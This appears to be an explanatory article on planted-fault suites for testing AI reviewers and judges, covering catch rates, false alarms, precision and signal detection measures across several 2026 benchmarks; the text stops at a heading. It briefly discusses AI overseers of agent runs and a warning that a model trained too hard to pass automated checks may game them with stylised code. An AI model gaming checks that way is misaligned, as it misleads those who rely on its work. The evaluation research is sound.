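# Planted-fault tests for AI reviewers: clean controls, fault prevalence and false-alarm rates

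## What a planted-fault suite is and how its results are counted

A planted-fault suite, or trap suite, is a set of finished pieces of work, some of which contain a fault that the suite's makers put there on purpose. Each piece of work is called an item, such as a scientific paper, a module of code, or a log of what an AI agent did. The sound items are called clean controls. The makers give the items to a reviewer, which may be a person, an AI model prompted to act as a judge, or an AI agent that can open files and run code. They record which items the reviewer objects to and compare the objections with their list of planted faults.

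Testers plant faults because they don't know in advance what faults ordinary work contains. If an AI reviewer passes a real paper, the paper may be sound or the reviewer may have missed something, and finding out means paying an expert to review it again. When testers plant a fault, they already know it is there.

The suites published in 2026 differ a good deal in composition. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into copies of 30 recent preprints and also gave each reviewer an untouched copy of every paper. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) edited single steps in correct runs of a scripted customer-support agent, producing 300 faulty runs to compare with 100 clean ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and used no clean papers.

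### The four outcomes

Suppose an AI reviewer receives 100 data analyses. The test's makers have replaced a genuine result in each of 50 analyses with a fabricated one, such as a regression coefficient that the accompanying code does not produce. The other 50 are sound. The reviewer must flag or clear each analysis, and it flags 40 of the faulty ones and 15 of the sound ones.

| | Faulty items (50) | Clean controls (50) | Total |
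|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags | 40 catches | 15 false alarms | 55 |
| Reviewer clears | 10 misses | 35 correct clearances | 45 |

All the basic rates come from these four cells.

| Rate | Meaning | Here | Items it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (sensitivity, recall) | Share of faulty items that the reviewer flags | 40/50 = 80% | Faulty only |
| False-alarm rate | Share of clean items that the reviewer flags | 15/50 = 30% | Clean only |
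| Specificity | Share of clean items that the reviewer clears | 35/50 = 70% | Clean only |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are really faulty | 40/55 = 73% | Both |
| Fault prevalence | Share of all items that are faulty | 50/100 = 50% | Both |

The last column matters more than it may seem to. The catch rate stays inside the left-hand column of the first table and the false-alarm rate inside the right-hand one, so the makers can double the number of clean controls without any arithmetical effect on the catch rate. (Whether the reviewer behaves differently when faults are scarce is an empirical question.) Precision runs across the top row and depends on how many items of each kind the makers happened to include. If p is the fault prevalence, C the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

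precision = pC / (pC + (1 − p)F).

If the same reviewer, with its 80% detection rate and 30% false-alarm rate, checks 10 faulty analyses and 90 sound ones, it catches 8 of the faulty ones and raises 27 false alarms. Its precision drops from 73% to 23%.

Mohammadi's suite shows the same effect with real data. A judge that read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the clean ones. Three in four runs were faulty, so about 85% of its flags were on faulty runs. Mohammadi calculates that this share would fall to 9% if faults made up 5% of real traffic. The mix of faulty and clean runs also affects accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right (75% in the earlier example), and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate (76%). Discriminability (d′), which measures a reviewer's skill, and the criterion, which measures its readiness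 to flag, can be calculated from the catch rate and the false-alarm rate alone.

### Other names, other denominators

Published results often use different names for these rates, and some names can refer to more than one rate. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 114 pairs of hardware modules, one buggy and one correct in each pair, and reported a "FAR" for each model. FAR here means false acceptance rate, the share of buggy modules that the model accepted, which is the miss rate. GPT-4.1 had a FAR of 1.8%, which a reader could mistake for a low false-alarm rate, but it rejected 58.8% of the correct modules.

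Zubeldia and colleagues calculate the false-positive rate with an unusual denominator, the number of flags a reviewer raises on clean papers. The rate is the share of those flags that their adjudicators judged clearly false. It is a reasonable guide to how far an author should trust a given flag, but it does not measure how often a reviewer flags a sound paper. On the 15 clean machine-learning papers, a longer prompt cut GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9, but the rate rose from 9% to 13% because total flags fell proportionally more, from 131 to 69.

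The two-by-two table needs one verdict per item. Mahmud's reviewers had to return one (correct, buggy or abstain), but peer-review tools return lists of comments. The multi-agent reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built raised 106 flags on 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, so counting a paper as flagged if it received any comment would probably give a false-alarm rate near 100%. Anyone who wants item-level rates from such a tool has to ask it for an overall verdict as well, or decide before the run how serious a comment must be to count.

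They also need a rule for replies that are not verdicts. Mahmud scored abstentions and invalid outputs as wrong when calculating accuracy. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, first scored 14 failed calls as reviews that found nothing, then excluded them, reasoning that a failed call is not a review. This choice affected the p-value of one comparison between two reviewer models, which was 0.020 with the failed calls excluded and 0.071 with them included.

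### Credited catches

A flag counts as a credited catch only if it names the planted fault, because a reviewer can flag a faulty item for an unrelated reason. Of the 40 flagged faulty analyses, 28 have flags that point to the fabricated coefficient. The other 12 flags cite a small sample or a missing robustness check and never mention the coefficient. Counting those 12 as misses lowers the catch rate from 40/50 (80%) to 28/50 (56%).

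How much the rule changes the results depends on the reviewer. Mahmud had AI judges, with some human checking, read the explanations behind all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts, and 94% of the explanations cited the real defect. The stricter count hardly changed the strongest models' results. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41%. It also rejected 41% of the correct modules, and a reviewer that objects so often will flag many faulty modules without identifying the actual defect. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, which rejected 59% and 29% of the correct modules, both flagged a module whose reset was wrong, but the defect they cited was legal syntax.

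The makers of a suite have to write down whether "names the planted fault" means reporting the observable failure or identifying its root cause. A reviewer who correctly reports that a function gives the wrong output but blames the wrong cause would earn credit only under the first rule. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) took cases where a model had correctly called a program buggy and compared its explanation with the known bug. The explanation matched the observable failure in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the set of programs, but matched the type of bug, the root cause, in only 38% to 75%.

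A person or program then has to apply the rule to free text. Song's automatic matcher awarded points for line number, shared keywords and error type, but a matching line number was enough to earn credit, so a reviewer could be credited with catching a fault for an irrelevant comment on the right line. It also compared findings with Korean keywords although some reviews were in English, so those reviews may have lost credit they deserved. AI judges interpret text better than keyword matchers, but they have their own biases. Both judges in Mahmud's audit rated explanations from their own model family more favourably, one by up to 9 percentage points.

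Some suites avoid most of this by restricting the form of the answer. In the automated benchmark of *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a framework for AI research agents, an AI auditor labels claims from a finished research report as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Only "misrepresented" counts as a detection, and a script can check it against the list of claims that the benchmark's makers corrupted. Nobody has to interpret a paragraph of criticism to score the auditor, though it could still flag a corrupted claim for a bad reason.

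In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) counted a fault as caught only if the AI judge also gave the right reason. The judges checked whether the technical standard cited in an answer was still in force, and had to pick a reason for each objection from a fixed list. The right reason was that a newer document had replaced the cited one. When the judges had both documents and nothing else, this requirement barely changed the counts. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 38 catches out of 48 to 37, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost none.

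The false-alarm rate on the clean controls depends heavily on which objections count. Claude raised some objection to 19 of the 48 sound answers that cited the newer document, but it never made the mistake under test, which was to call a current document out of date. Its false-alarm rate is therefore about 40% if every objection counts and zero if only that mistake does. Gemini objected to 22 of the answers and also never made that mistake.

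The same standard should apply to faulty and clean items. Suppose that 6 of the 15 false alarms in the running example accuse a genuine result of being fabricated, while the other 9 raise unrelated complaints. If any flag counts, the reviewer scores 80% on faulty items and 30% on clean ones. If only accusations of fabrication count, and those on faulty items must identify the right target, it scores 56% and 12%. Either pair is a fair description, but combining the 80% with the 12% makes the reviewer look better than it is, and combining the 56% with the 30% makes it look worse. "False-alarm rate" ordinarily means the share of clean items that receive any flag, so the narrower count needs its own label.

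### Error seeding and inserted test images

The practice of planting faults in software came from radar. Operators of SAGE, the American air-defence system, spent long shifts watching for very rare events, and the system inserted artificial ones to keep them alert and to estimate how well each was performing. Gerald Weinberg, a writer on the psychology of programming, similarly proposed hiding known errors in a program to see how quickly its author finds them. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM used seeded errors to estimate how many errors remained in a program. If testers find 15 of 20 seeded errors and 30 real ones, they have presumably found about three quarters of the real ones too, so the program originally had about 40 and about 10 remain.

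The estimate holds only if seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones, and often they are not. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reports that people tend to seed faults that are simple to define, which may be why seeding has predicted the number of remaining easy errors well but the number of hard ones badly. In a similar result for AI reviewers, 12 models checked 42 hardware designs for which Mahmud had both a real bug and an artificial one made by a single edit. They missed the real bug in 28 of 504 attempts and the artificial one in 9 of 504.

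Airports adopted the idea on a much larger scale. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was bringing threat image projection to its checkpoints. The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's real bag. After the screener presses a button, it reveals whether the threat was fictional. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report that such images typically appear in 1% to 4% of bags. Their analysis of about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport provides better evidence of realism than most planted-fault suites have, because a screener's score predicted the results of covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through.

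The usual score is the hit rate alone, which is the same as the catch rate. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain why the cabin-baggage version cannot supply a valid false-alarm rate. The machine keeps no record of bags that the screener correctly clears, and when a screener stops a bag that contains a real weapon, the machine logs an alarm without a test image, just as it would for a harmless bag. These recorded alarms ranged from 0% for one screener to 19% for another, so the screeners clearly differed in how readily they pressed the button, and pressing it more readily also raises the hit rate. For hold baggage, where screeners do not see the passengers, the software can insert pictures of whole bags. In the version that Hofer and Schwaninger studied, half of those pictures showed harmless bags, each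 identical to a bag that appeared elsewhere with a bomb inside, and the machine recorded false alarms and correct clearances as well as hits and misses.

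## Why a catch rate on its own misleads

A script that prints "flag" for every item has a catch rate of 100%. On the 100 data analyses in the earlier example, it would catch all 50 fabricated coefficients, ten more than the reviewer that read the analyses. It would also flag all 50 sound analyses, but a tester who looked only at the faulty half would rank the script first.

Most reviewers are neither blind nor perfect, and a little algebra shows why the catch rate can't place them. Suppose a reviewer recognises a share k of the faults, and flags everything else, faulty or sound, at a guessing rate g. Then

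catch rate = k + (1 − k)g, and false-alarm rate = g.

A reviewer can reach a 90% catch rate by recognising 90% of the faults and never guessing, by recognising half of them and flagging 80% of everything else, or by recognising none and flagging 90% of whatever it receives. The catch rate alone doesn't separate recognition from guessing. Testers also need clean controls, which reveal the guessing rate because any flags on them are guesses. Treating recognition as all-or-nothing is a crude simplification, since real suspicion comes in degrees, but the ambiguity doesn't depend on it.

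In Mohammadi's customer-support suite, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model instructed to check each step of a run flagged 99% of the faulty runs. This was the highest catch rate of the five judges in the study, but the model also flagged all 100 clean runs, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same instructions flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the clean ones.

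In the same suite, the judge that read only the request and the agent's final reply got credit for catching faults it could not have seen. Four of the six fault types, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check, leave the reply unchanged, so the judge received identical text for the faulty run and the clean run it was based on. It still "caught" between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, because it flagged such requests that often whether or not there was a fault.

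Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread among four models in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* A backtest runs a trading strategy on past market data, and its author can rig it by, for example, letting the strategy use future prices. The models reviewed code for 48 rigged backtests and 48 matched clean ones, with a prompt that mentioned clean items were common. Three models caught all 48 rigged backtests, but they flagged 0, 8 and 38 of the clean ones. The fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, flagged no clean backtests but missed six rigged ones, so by catch rate it ranks last, below GPT-4o mini, the model that flagged 38 clean ones.

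How readily a model flags faults can also depend on its prompt. Ulesov and colleagues changed only the role that the prompt assigned to DeepSeek V4 Flash. As an "auditor", the model caught all 48 rigged backtests and flagged no clean ones. As a "skeptical reviewer", it also caught all 48 but raised five false alarms. As a "risk manager", it caught 46 and raised six false alarms.

### RTLReviewBench

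Mahmud's hardware benchmark shows the problem across a wider range of models. It consists of pairs of modules written to the same specification, and only one module in each pair passes the reference simulation. Of the 114 bugs, 97 are real mistakes made by AI code generators, and engineers wrote the other 17 by hand. The reviewer sees the specification and only one of the two modules, and has to judge the code without running it.

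When Mahmud ran the test in November 2026, 11 of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. The same 11 rejected anywhere from 1.8% to 58.8% of the correct modules. Five of them show how little the catch rate separates them:

| Model | Bugs caught (of 114) | Catch rate | Correct modules rejected (of 114) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 110 | 96.5% | 2 | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 110 | 96.5% | 33 | 28.9% |
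| Gemma 4 31B | 110 | 96.5% | 44 | 38.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 112 | 98.2% | 17 | 14.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 112 | 98.2% | 67 | 58.8% |

An engineer choosing by catch rate alone would pick GPT-4.1, which catches two more faulty modules than Claude Haiku 5.5 but rejects most of the correct code. Ranking models by F1 doesn't reliably fix this problem. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026), the models with the highest F1 typically came last on a balanced pairwise measure.

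Across all 12 models, Mahmud counted 325 false rejections and 59 misses, a ratio of 5.5 to one. Llama 3.3 70B made 30 of the misses, and without it the ratio is 9.6 to one (278 to 29). Gemini 3.1 Pro missed one bug and rejected only six correct modules, so a high catch rate doesn't require this many false rejections.

The models rejected correct code for a few recurring reasons. They misapplied Verilog's rules, invented requirements about timing or reset style, or objected to legal constructs from a newer dialect. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, reported 98% confidence that a multiplication would lose its upper bits, although Verilog's width rules preserve them. Models reviewing Python behave similarly. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In nearly half, the model claimed that the algorithm was wrong,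 often without giving an input on which it would fail. Complaints about style were rare.

Counting a catch only when the explanation names the real defect exposes some of this over-flagging, but less than one might hope. In Mahmud's audit of correct "buggy" verdicts, 75 explanations failed to name the real defect. Of these, 50 asserted a defect that did not exist (a human check confirmed this for 48), and most of the rest were vague. The stricter count lowers GPT-4.1's catch rate from 98.2% to 90.4% and leaves Claude Haiku 5.5 at 96.5%. This ranks the two models correctly, but it separates them by only 6 points, while their false-alarm rates differ by 57. GPT-4.1 usually finds the real bug in a faulty module, but it also reports bugs in correct ones, which a test can reveal only if it includes correct modules.

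Wrong labels distorted the miss counts too. In six of the benchmark's original 120 pairs, the "buggy" module was logically equivalent to the correct one and failed only because of how the simulator handles delays and the first instant of a run. The models mostly passed these modules, and the test scored each pass as a miss. These six pairs, 5% of the total, produced 59 of the 118 apparent misses and roughly doubled the miss rate, from 4.3% to 8.2%. They also made most models seem to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one fine-tuned code generator, but all of those apparent misses came from three modules with explicit delays.

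Mahmud removed the six pairs, but one of the 114 controls is still questionable. It is a "correct" module that contradicts one cell of the table in its own specification, and all 12 models rejected it. Those 12 rejections are included in the 325, although the models were arguably right.

The choice of fault can also raise a catch rate. On the 42 designs with both kinds of bug, switching from real bugs to artificial ones raised the models' catch rate from 94.4% to 98.2%. The share of correct modules they rejected was nearly the same (22% and 21%), as expected, because the correct modules were identical. A tester who used only artificial bugs and reported only catches would have overstated how well the models catch real bugs and missed their main weakness, which was rejecting correct modules.

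Mahmud also collected the 22 pairs on which at least half of the models had erred. There the average accuracy fell from 86% to 67%, and false rejections still outnumbered misses. (The selection guarantees low scores for these 12 models, so the harder set is mainly useful for testing new ones.)

### When a better prompt looks worse

Mahmud's default format put the verdict before the explanation. In 15 responses, a model gave one verdict and then an explanation that led to the opposite one. Mahmud tried reversing the order and telling the models to trace the circuit's behaviour before deciding.

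| Model | False rejections, verdict first | False rejections, reasoning first | Misses, verdict first | Misses, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67 | 22 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61 | 21 | 3 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 18 | 4 | 4 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, the largest gain in the study, even though its catch rate fell from 98% to 91%. Someone who measured only the catch rate would have concluded that the model's performance got worse.

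Whether the new prompt is an improvement depends on how much worse a miss is than a false rejection. With it, GPT-4.1 made 45 fewer false rejections and eight more misses, so with equal numbers of buggy and correct modules, the old prompt is better only if a miss is more than about 5.6 times as harmful as a false rejection. If a smaller share of the modules were buggy, that threshold would be higher. A team checking a chip design just before manufacture might well consider a miss that much worse, but it couldn't calculate the threshold from the catch rate alone.

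Where the verdict came in the answer mattered more than whether the models were told to reason. Across the three models in the table, putting the explanation before the verdict, with no other change, raised accuracy by about 8 points on average. When the models were told to trace the logic but still gave the verdict first, their answers got much longer and accuracy fell by about a point. Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model didn't help, because the model usually made the same mistake all five times.

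Most of the models were more reliable when they were shown both modules and asked which one conformed to the specification. But the weaker models often changed their choice when the order changed. An engineer reviewing new code also has no correct version to compare it with.

In Jin and Chen's experiment, relying on catch rate alone would have led to the opposite mistake, approving a harmful prompt change. On a set of short Python tasks, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs and rejected 184 correct ones when prompted only for a verdict. When also prompted for an explanation and a corrected program, it accepted almost no buggy programs but rejected 451 correct ones. The verdict came first in that prompt too, which may be part of the reason, given Mahmud's results.

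### A hundred planted errors and no clean papers

Litvak's test of AI peer review had no clean controls. Working with Claude, he drew up 62 categories of error found in experimental psychology and planted ten errors in each paper. The models caught the first set too easily, so he made later errors subtler, often by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how one paper's main outcome was calculated. Eleven systems then reviewed the papers, and an AI judge checked whether their comments precisely matched the planted errors.

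The number of planted errors caught ranged from 30 of 100 for Reviewer3, a commercial tool, to 71 for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort. Litvak says he did not measure false positives and doesn't know whether the comments that matched no planted error were correct. Some of those comments surely were correct, because the original papers already had flaws.

The flag-everything script would score zero here, because "this paper is flawed" matches no particular error. But a system can do something similar by writing many comments. Ranking the 11 systems by number of comments gives almost the same order as ranking them by catches, from Reviewer3 with 125 comments up to the two GPT-5.5 configurations with 512 and 704. The match could arise because better reviewers find more real problems or because longer reviews have more chances to touch a planted error, and the test can't separate the two explanations.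 At the top of the list, however, GPT-5.5 without the extra reasoning wrote 192 more comments than the winning configuration and caught five fewer errors.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on papers from eight fields. The best system, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the planted errors. They attribute much of OpenAIReview's advantage over a single prompt to its longer reviews, which averaged 19 comments per paper, compared with 3.7 for the single prompt. They also suggest that the catch rate understates Reviewer3's value because it returns a short list of priorities. That short list may partly explain its low score in both tests.

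Nguyen and colleagues could not measure precision either, because they would have needed expert annotators to tell false alarms from genuine flaws in the original papers. They had some evidence from a public version of OpenAIReview, where users voted down 283 comments. An AI judge classed 109 of these as false positives, the most common reason for a downvote, and another 49 as trivial nitpicks. Only 2.5% of comments received any vote, so the votes are weak evidence of how common false positives were overall.

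Reviewers with similar catch rates can differ in how often they make false claims. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared AI reviews of real code changes with human reviewers' comments. Four models each found about 30% of the issues that the humans had raised, but the share of fabricated comments ranged from 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 35% for Mistral Large 3. Fabricated comments were those that were factually wrong or about code that the model had not seen.

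Testing AI reviewers on untouched copies of papers can show which kinds of comment to distrust. Zubeldia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 with a long prompt caught 91% of the mathematical errors planted in machine-learning papers. On the untouched copies, however, adjudicators judged 67% of the leading systems' mathematical objections false, against 3% of their general ones. Part of that gap is expected, because a published paper probably has fewer real mathematical errors than debatable passages, but an author who receives a mathematical objection would still want to know how often such objections are false. Zubeldia and colleagues also surveyed 11 earlier systems and benchmarks, and only one had fully tested for false positives on clean papers.

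Litvak's design is better suited to finding the kinds of error that AI reviewers miss. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. In one paper he had removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system commented on either omission. One system wrote 704 comments and still missed all seven errors, so reluctance to comment can hardly explain those misses. The test can also compare a single system's performance across types of error. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, was among the best on methodological and statistical errors and among the weakest on causal inference, and readiness to comment doesn't obviously explain that pattern.

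Litvak's results on pooling need more caution. Together the 11 systems caught 93 errors, and he concludes that combining models is a powerful way to find problems. But adding any reviewer to a pool, even the script, cannot lower the pool's catch rate. To get those 93 catches, someone would have to read about 3,600 comments, or fewer if a program could merge duplicates.

Mahmud's results on correct modules show that pooling reviewers can increase false alarms. When either Claude Haiku 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash could reject a module, the pair missed no bugs but rejected 16 correct modules, while Haiku alone rejected two. When Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to agree before rejecting a module, they missed four bugs and rejected one correct module.

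### When a catch rate is enough

The best defence of catch-only testing is that a flag may take minutes to check while a missed fault may cost weeks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's automated code reviewer and give a formula that makes this argument precise. Let q be the probability that a flag is correct, S the cost that a correct flag saves, V the cost of checking the flag and A the further damage from a false alarm. The flag is worth raising if

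qS − V − (1 − q)A > 0, which is the same as q > (V + A)/(S + A).

Suppose that an undetected bug causes 40 hours of work, that checking a flag takes 15 minutes and that a false alarm wastes another 15. A flag is worth raising if it has more than a 1.2% chance of being right. A reviewer could be wrong dozens of times for every bug it found and still save time overall. If the bug would cause only two hours of work, the threshold rises to 22%.

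However, a low threshold can also justify using the script. If 5% of modules are buggy, each of the script's flags has a 5% chance of being right, well above 1.2%. But a bare "flag" gives the engineer nothing to check in 15 minutes, so they have to review the whole module. If a full review did take only 15 minutes, the team should review every module and do without the AI. The same applies to automatic checks, since a team that can easily simulate every module the AI rejects can usually simulate every module it has.

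So the defence holds when the reviewer's flags make checking much faster. Checking a flag such as "The coefficient in row 3 does not match the script's output" takes a minute, whereas finding that discrepancy unaided could take an afternoon. A tester who relies on this defence should credit only catches that name the fault, and should report how many flags the reviewer raised, because the time spent on quick checks adds up.

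The formula also assumes that each false alarm does the same harm, when in practice the harm probably grows as people lose patience. Trębacz and colleagues observe that developers bypass tools that are slow or noisy, and a reviewer's catches are of no use if nobody reads them. They deliberately accepted fewer catches from their deployed reviewer to reduce false alarms.

Trębacz and colleagues take the opposite view of the automated checks that score a model's code during training. No developer has to read those flags, so they prioritise catching as many mistakes as possible and accept oversensitive checks. A catch rate is closer to sufficient here than in any other use, but false alarms still matter. They warn that a model trained too hard to pass such checks may start to write overly cautious or stylised code.

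A tester who can't include clean controls can still limit over-flagging by allowing every reviewer the same number of comments, say its five most serious per paper. Reviewers then gain nothing by writing more, and the catch rate becomes a fair measure of how well each one chooses its five comments. An author still can't tell from the catch rate how many of those five to believe.

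## Measuring catches and false alarms together

A regression coefficient that looks slightly too large can make a reviewer doubt an analysis without settling whether it is faulty. Signal detection theory is the standard way to score such judgements, and it gives formulas for discriminability and the criterion. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) dates the theory's modern form to the early 1950s, when statisticians and perception researchers arrived at it at about the same time.

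### Two distributions and a criterion

If a tester could measure how much suspicion each item raises in a reviewer and plot the results, the clean items would form a bell-shaped hump. Most would raise a little suspicion, and a few, such as a sound analysis with an unusual method, would raise a lot. The faulty items would form a second hump at higher levels of suspicion. The two humps would overlap because some well-hidden faults raise less suspicion than some odd-looking clean items.

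The reviewer sets a line on this scale, called the criterion, and flags everything to the right of it. The catch rate is the share of the faulty hump that falls to the right of the line, and the false-alarm rate is the same share of the clean hump. Moving the line left raises both rates, and moving it right lowers both. The reviewer can catch more faults with fewer false alarms only if the humps overlap less.

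*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example from medicine. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which the profession found disturbing and mysterious. This was partly because radiologists used different thresholds when classifying X-rays.

Discriminability, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two humps in standard deviations. The criterion value, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the humps to the reviewer's line. Nobody can see the humps, but the two rates are enough to estimate both numbers:

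d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z (NORM.S.INV in Excel) converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell faulty items from clean ones. The reviewer flags items readily when c is negative and only on strong evidence when c is positive.

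| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 6% |
| z(catch rate) | 1.282 | 0.524 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.524 | −1.555 |
| d′ | 1.81 | 2.08 |
| c | −0.38 | 0.52 |

Reviewer B catches fewer faults but is better at telling faulty items from clean ones. If reviewer A flagged only 6% of clean items, the theory predicts that it would catch about 60% of the faults, compared with B's 70%. If B flagged clean items as often as A does, it would catch about 94%.

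The same calculation helps explain a result from Mahmud's hardware benchmark, where asking GPT-4.1 to reason before its verdict raised its accuracy but lowered its catch rate. The new prompt moved the criterion c from −1.16 to −0.24, so the model's bias toward rejecting modules became much weaker. Its d′ also rose, from 1.89 to 2.22, but with 114 modules of each kind, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Most of the gain in accuracy probably came from the change in criterion.

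Values of c from different suites are hard to compare because c is measured from the midpoint between the humps, which moves with the difficulty of the faults. Suppose a reviewer's line always sits one standard deviation above the centre of the clean hump, giving a false-alarm rate of 16%. Then c is −0.5 in a suite of obvious faults, with the faulty hump centred at 3, and +0.5 in a suite of subtle faults, with the faulty hump centred at 1, although the reviewer's line hasn't moved.

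In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for tests of whether language models know when to act. They also found that an apparent criterion can reflect a preference for one answer word. When they reversed the question so that "No" meant "act", they found that four of 16 models had seemed reluctant to act mainly because they favoured the word "No". A tester can check for this by sometimes asking whether an item is faulty and sometimes whether it is sound.

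### Rates of 0% and 100%

z(0%) and z(100%) are infinite, so the formulas fail for a reviewer that catches everything or never raises a false alarm. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction. It adds 0.5 to the number of flags in each group and 1 to the number of items in each group before the tester calculates the rates. Stanislaw and Todorov report that its advocates apply it to every reviewer, whether or not any rate is extreme.

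With the correction, the d′ for a perfect score depends on the size of the suite. DeepSeek V4 Flash's perfect record as an "auditor" of Ulesov and colleagues' 48 pairs of backtests gives a d′ of 4.64. A perfect record on ten faulty and ten clean items gives 3.38.

Unequal group sizes can also push d′ below zero when a model flags nothing. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted contradictions between distant sections of long documents and divided each document among five AI workers. Three models caught none of the 160 contradictions and raised no false alarms in 96 checks of clean versions. All three get a d′ of −0.17 and a c of 2.65. A negative d′ normally means worse than guessing, but these models get one only because the correction adds half a flag to each group and the groups differ in size. Fukui rightly declines to interpret c for these models, but does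 interpret it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose d′ of 0.55 rests on three catches. A single false alarm would have cut that d′ to 0.14.

A catch rate near 100% also makes d′ unstable. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI overseers to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. In one version, the evidence didn't identify which restaurant each customer review described. The overseers then rejected 60% of the correct recommendations when these came with a long account of how carefully the assistant had checked them, up from 39% with no account. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% and c from −0.94 to −1.58, but d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68.

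Chen and colleagues conclude that the overseers became more suspicious and no less able. The evidence for greater suspicion is strong, but the evidence on ability is weaker because the overseers caught all of the roughly 285 errors they judged with the long account, and one miss would have lowered d′ from 2.68 to about 2.3. Wixted advises fixing the test first in such cases, since frequent scores of 0% or 100% can mean that the test is too easy or too short.

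### When the humps differ in width

d′ is independent of the criterion only if both humps are bell-shaped and equally wide. As Stanislaw and Todorov point out, a tester with one yes-or-no verdict per item can't check this and needs graded scores.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether the evidence distributions for correct and wrong answers are equally wide. It used three small language models answering factual questions, and took the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. In all 42 conditions, the distribution for wrong answers was narrower, at about 0.5 to 0.9 times the width of the distribution for correct answers. Planted faults may show a similar pattern, since a suite that mixes glaring and subtle faults should produce a wide distribution for faulty items.

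If s is the width of the clean hump divided by the width of the faulty one, the alternative to d′ is

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [s·z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)].

When s is 0.6, B's lead over A grows (B scores 2.27 and A scores 1.57). But A leads if the clean hump is more than about 1.36 times as wide as the faulty one.

The all-or-nothing model of recognition and guessing also favours A. Under that model, the share of faults that a reviewer recognises is (catch rate − false-alarm rate)/(1 − false-alarm rate), which is 86% for A and 68% for B. Wixted argues that every measure of accuracy implies a theory of how the observer decides, and here two theories give opposite rankings of A and B. Graded scores can help decide between the theories. When one reviewer has both the higher catch rate and the lower false-alarm rate, these measures all favour that reviewer.

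### Youden's J and balanced accuracy

Youden's J is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950 for medical tests. Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and specificity, which equals (J + 1)/2, so the two measures always rank reviewers in the same order. Reviewer A has a J of 0.60 and a balanced accuracy of 80%, and reviewer B has 0.64 and 82%. Both measures are easier to explain than d′ and need no correction for extreme rates.

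Neither J nor balanced accuracy shows which way a reviewer errs. A reviewer that catches 90% of faults and has a 30% false-alarm rate gets the same J as one that catches 70% and has a 10% false-alarm rate. Dong and colleagues give a real example from a test of whether models call a software tool when they should. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

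J also reflects both skill and readiness to flag, as Stanislaw and Todorov note. If B kept its d′ of 2.08 but moved its threshold to the midpoint, its J would rise from 0.64 to 0.70. With the same d′ and a stricter threshold of c = 1.5, its J would fall to 0.32.

### The ROC curve

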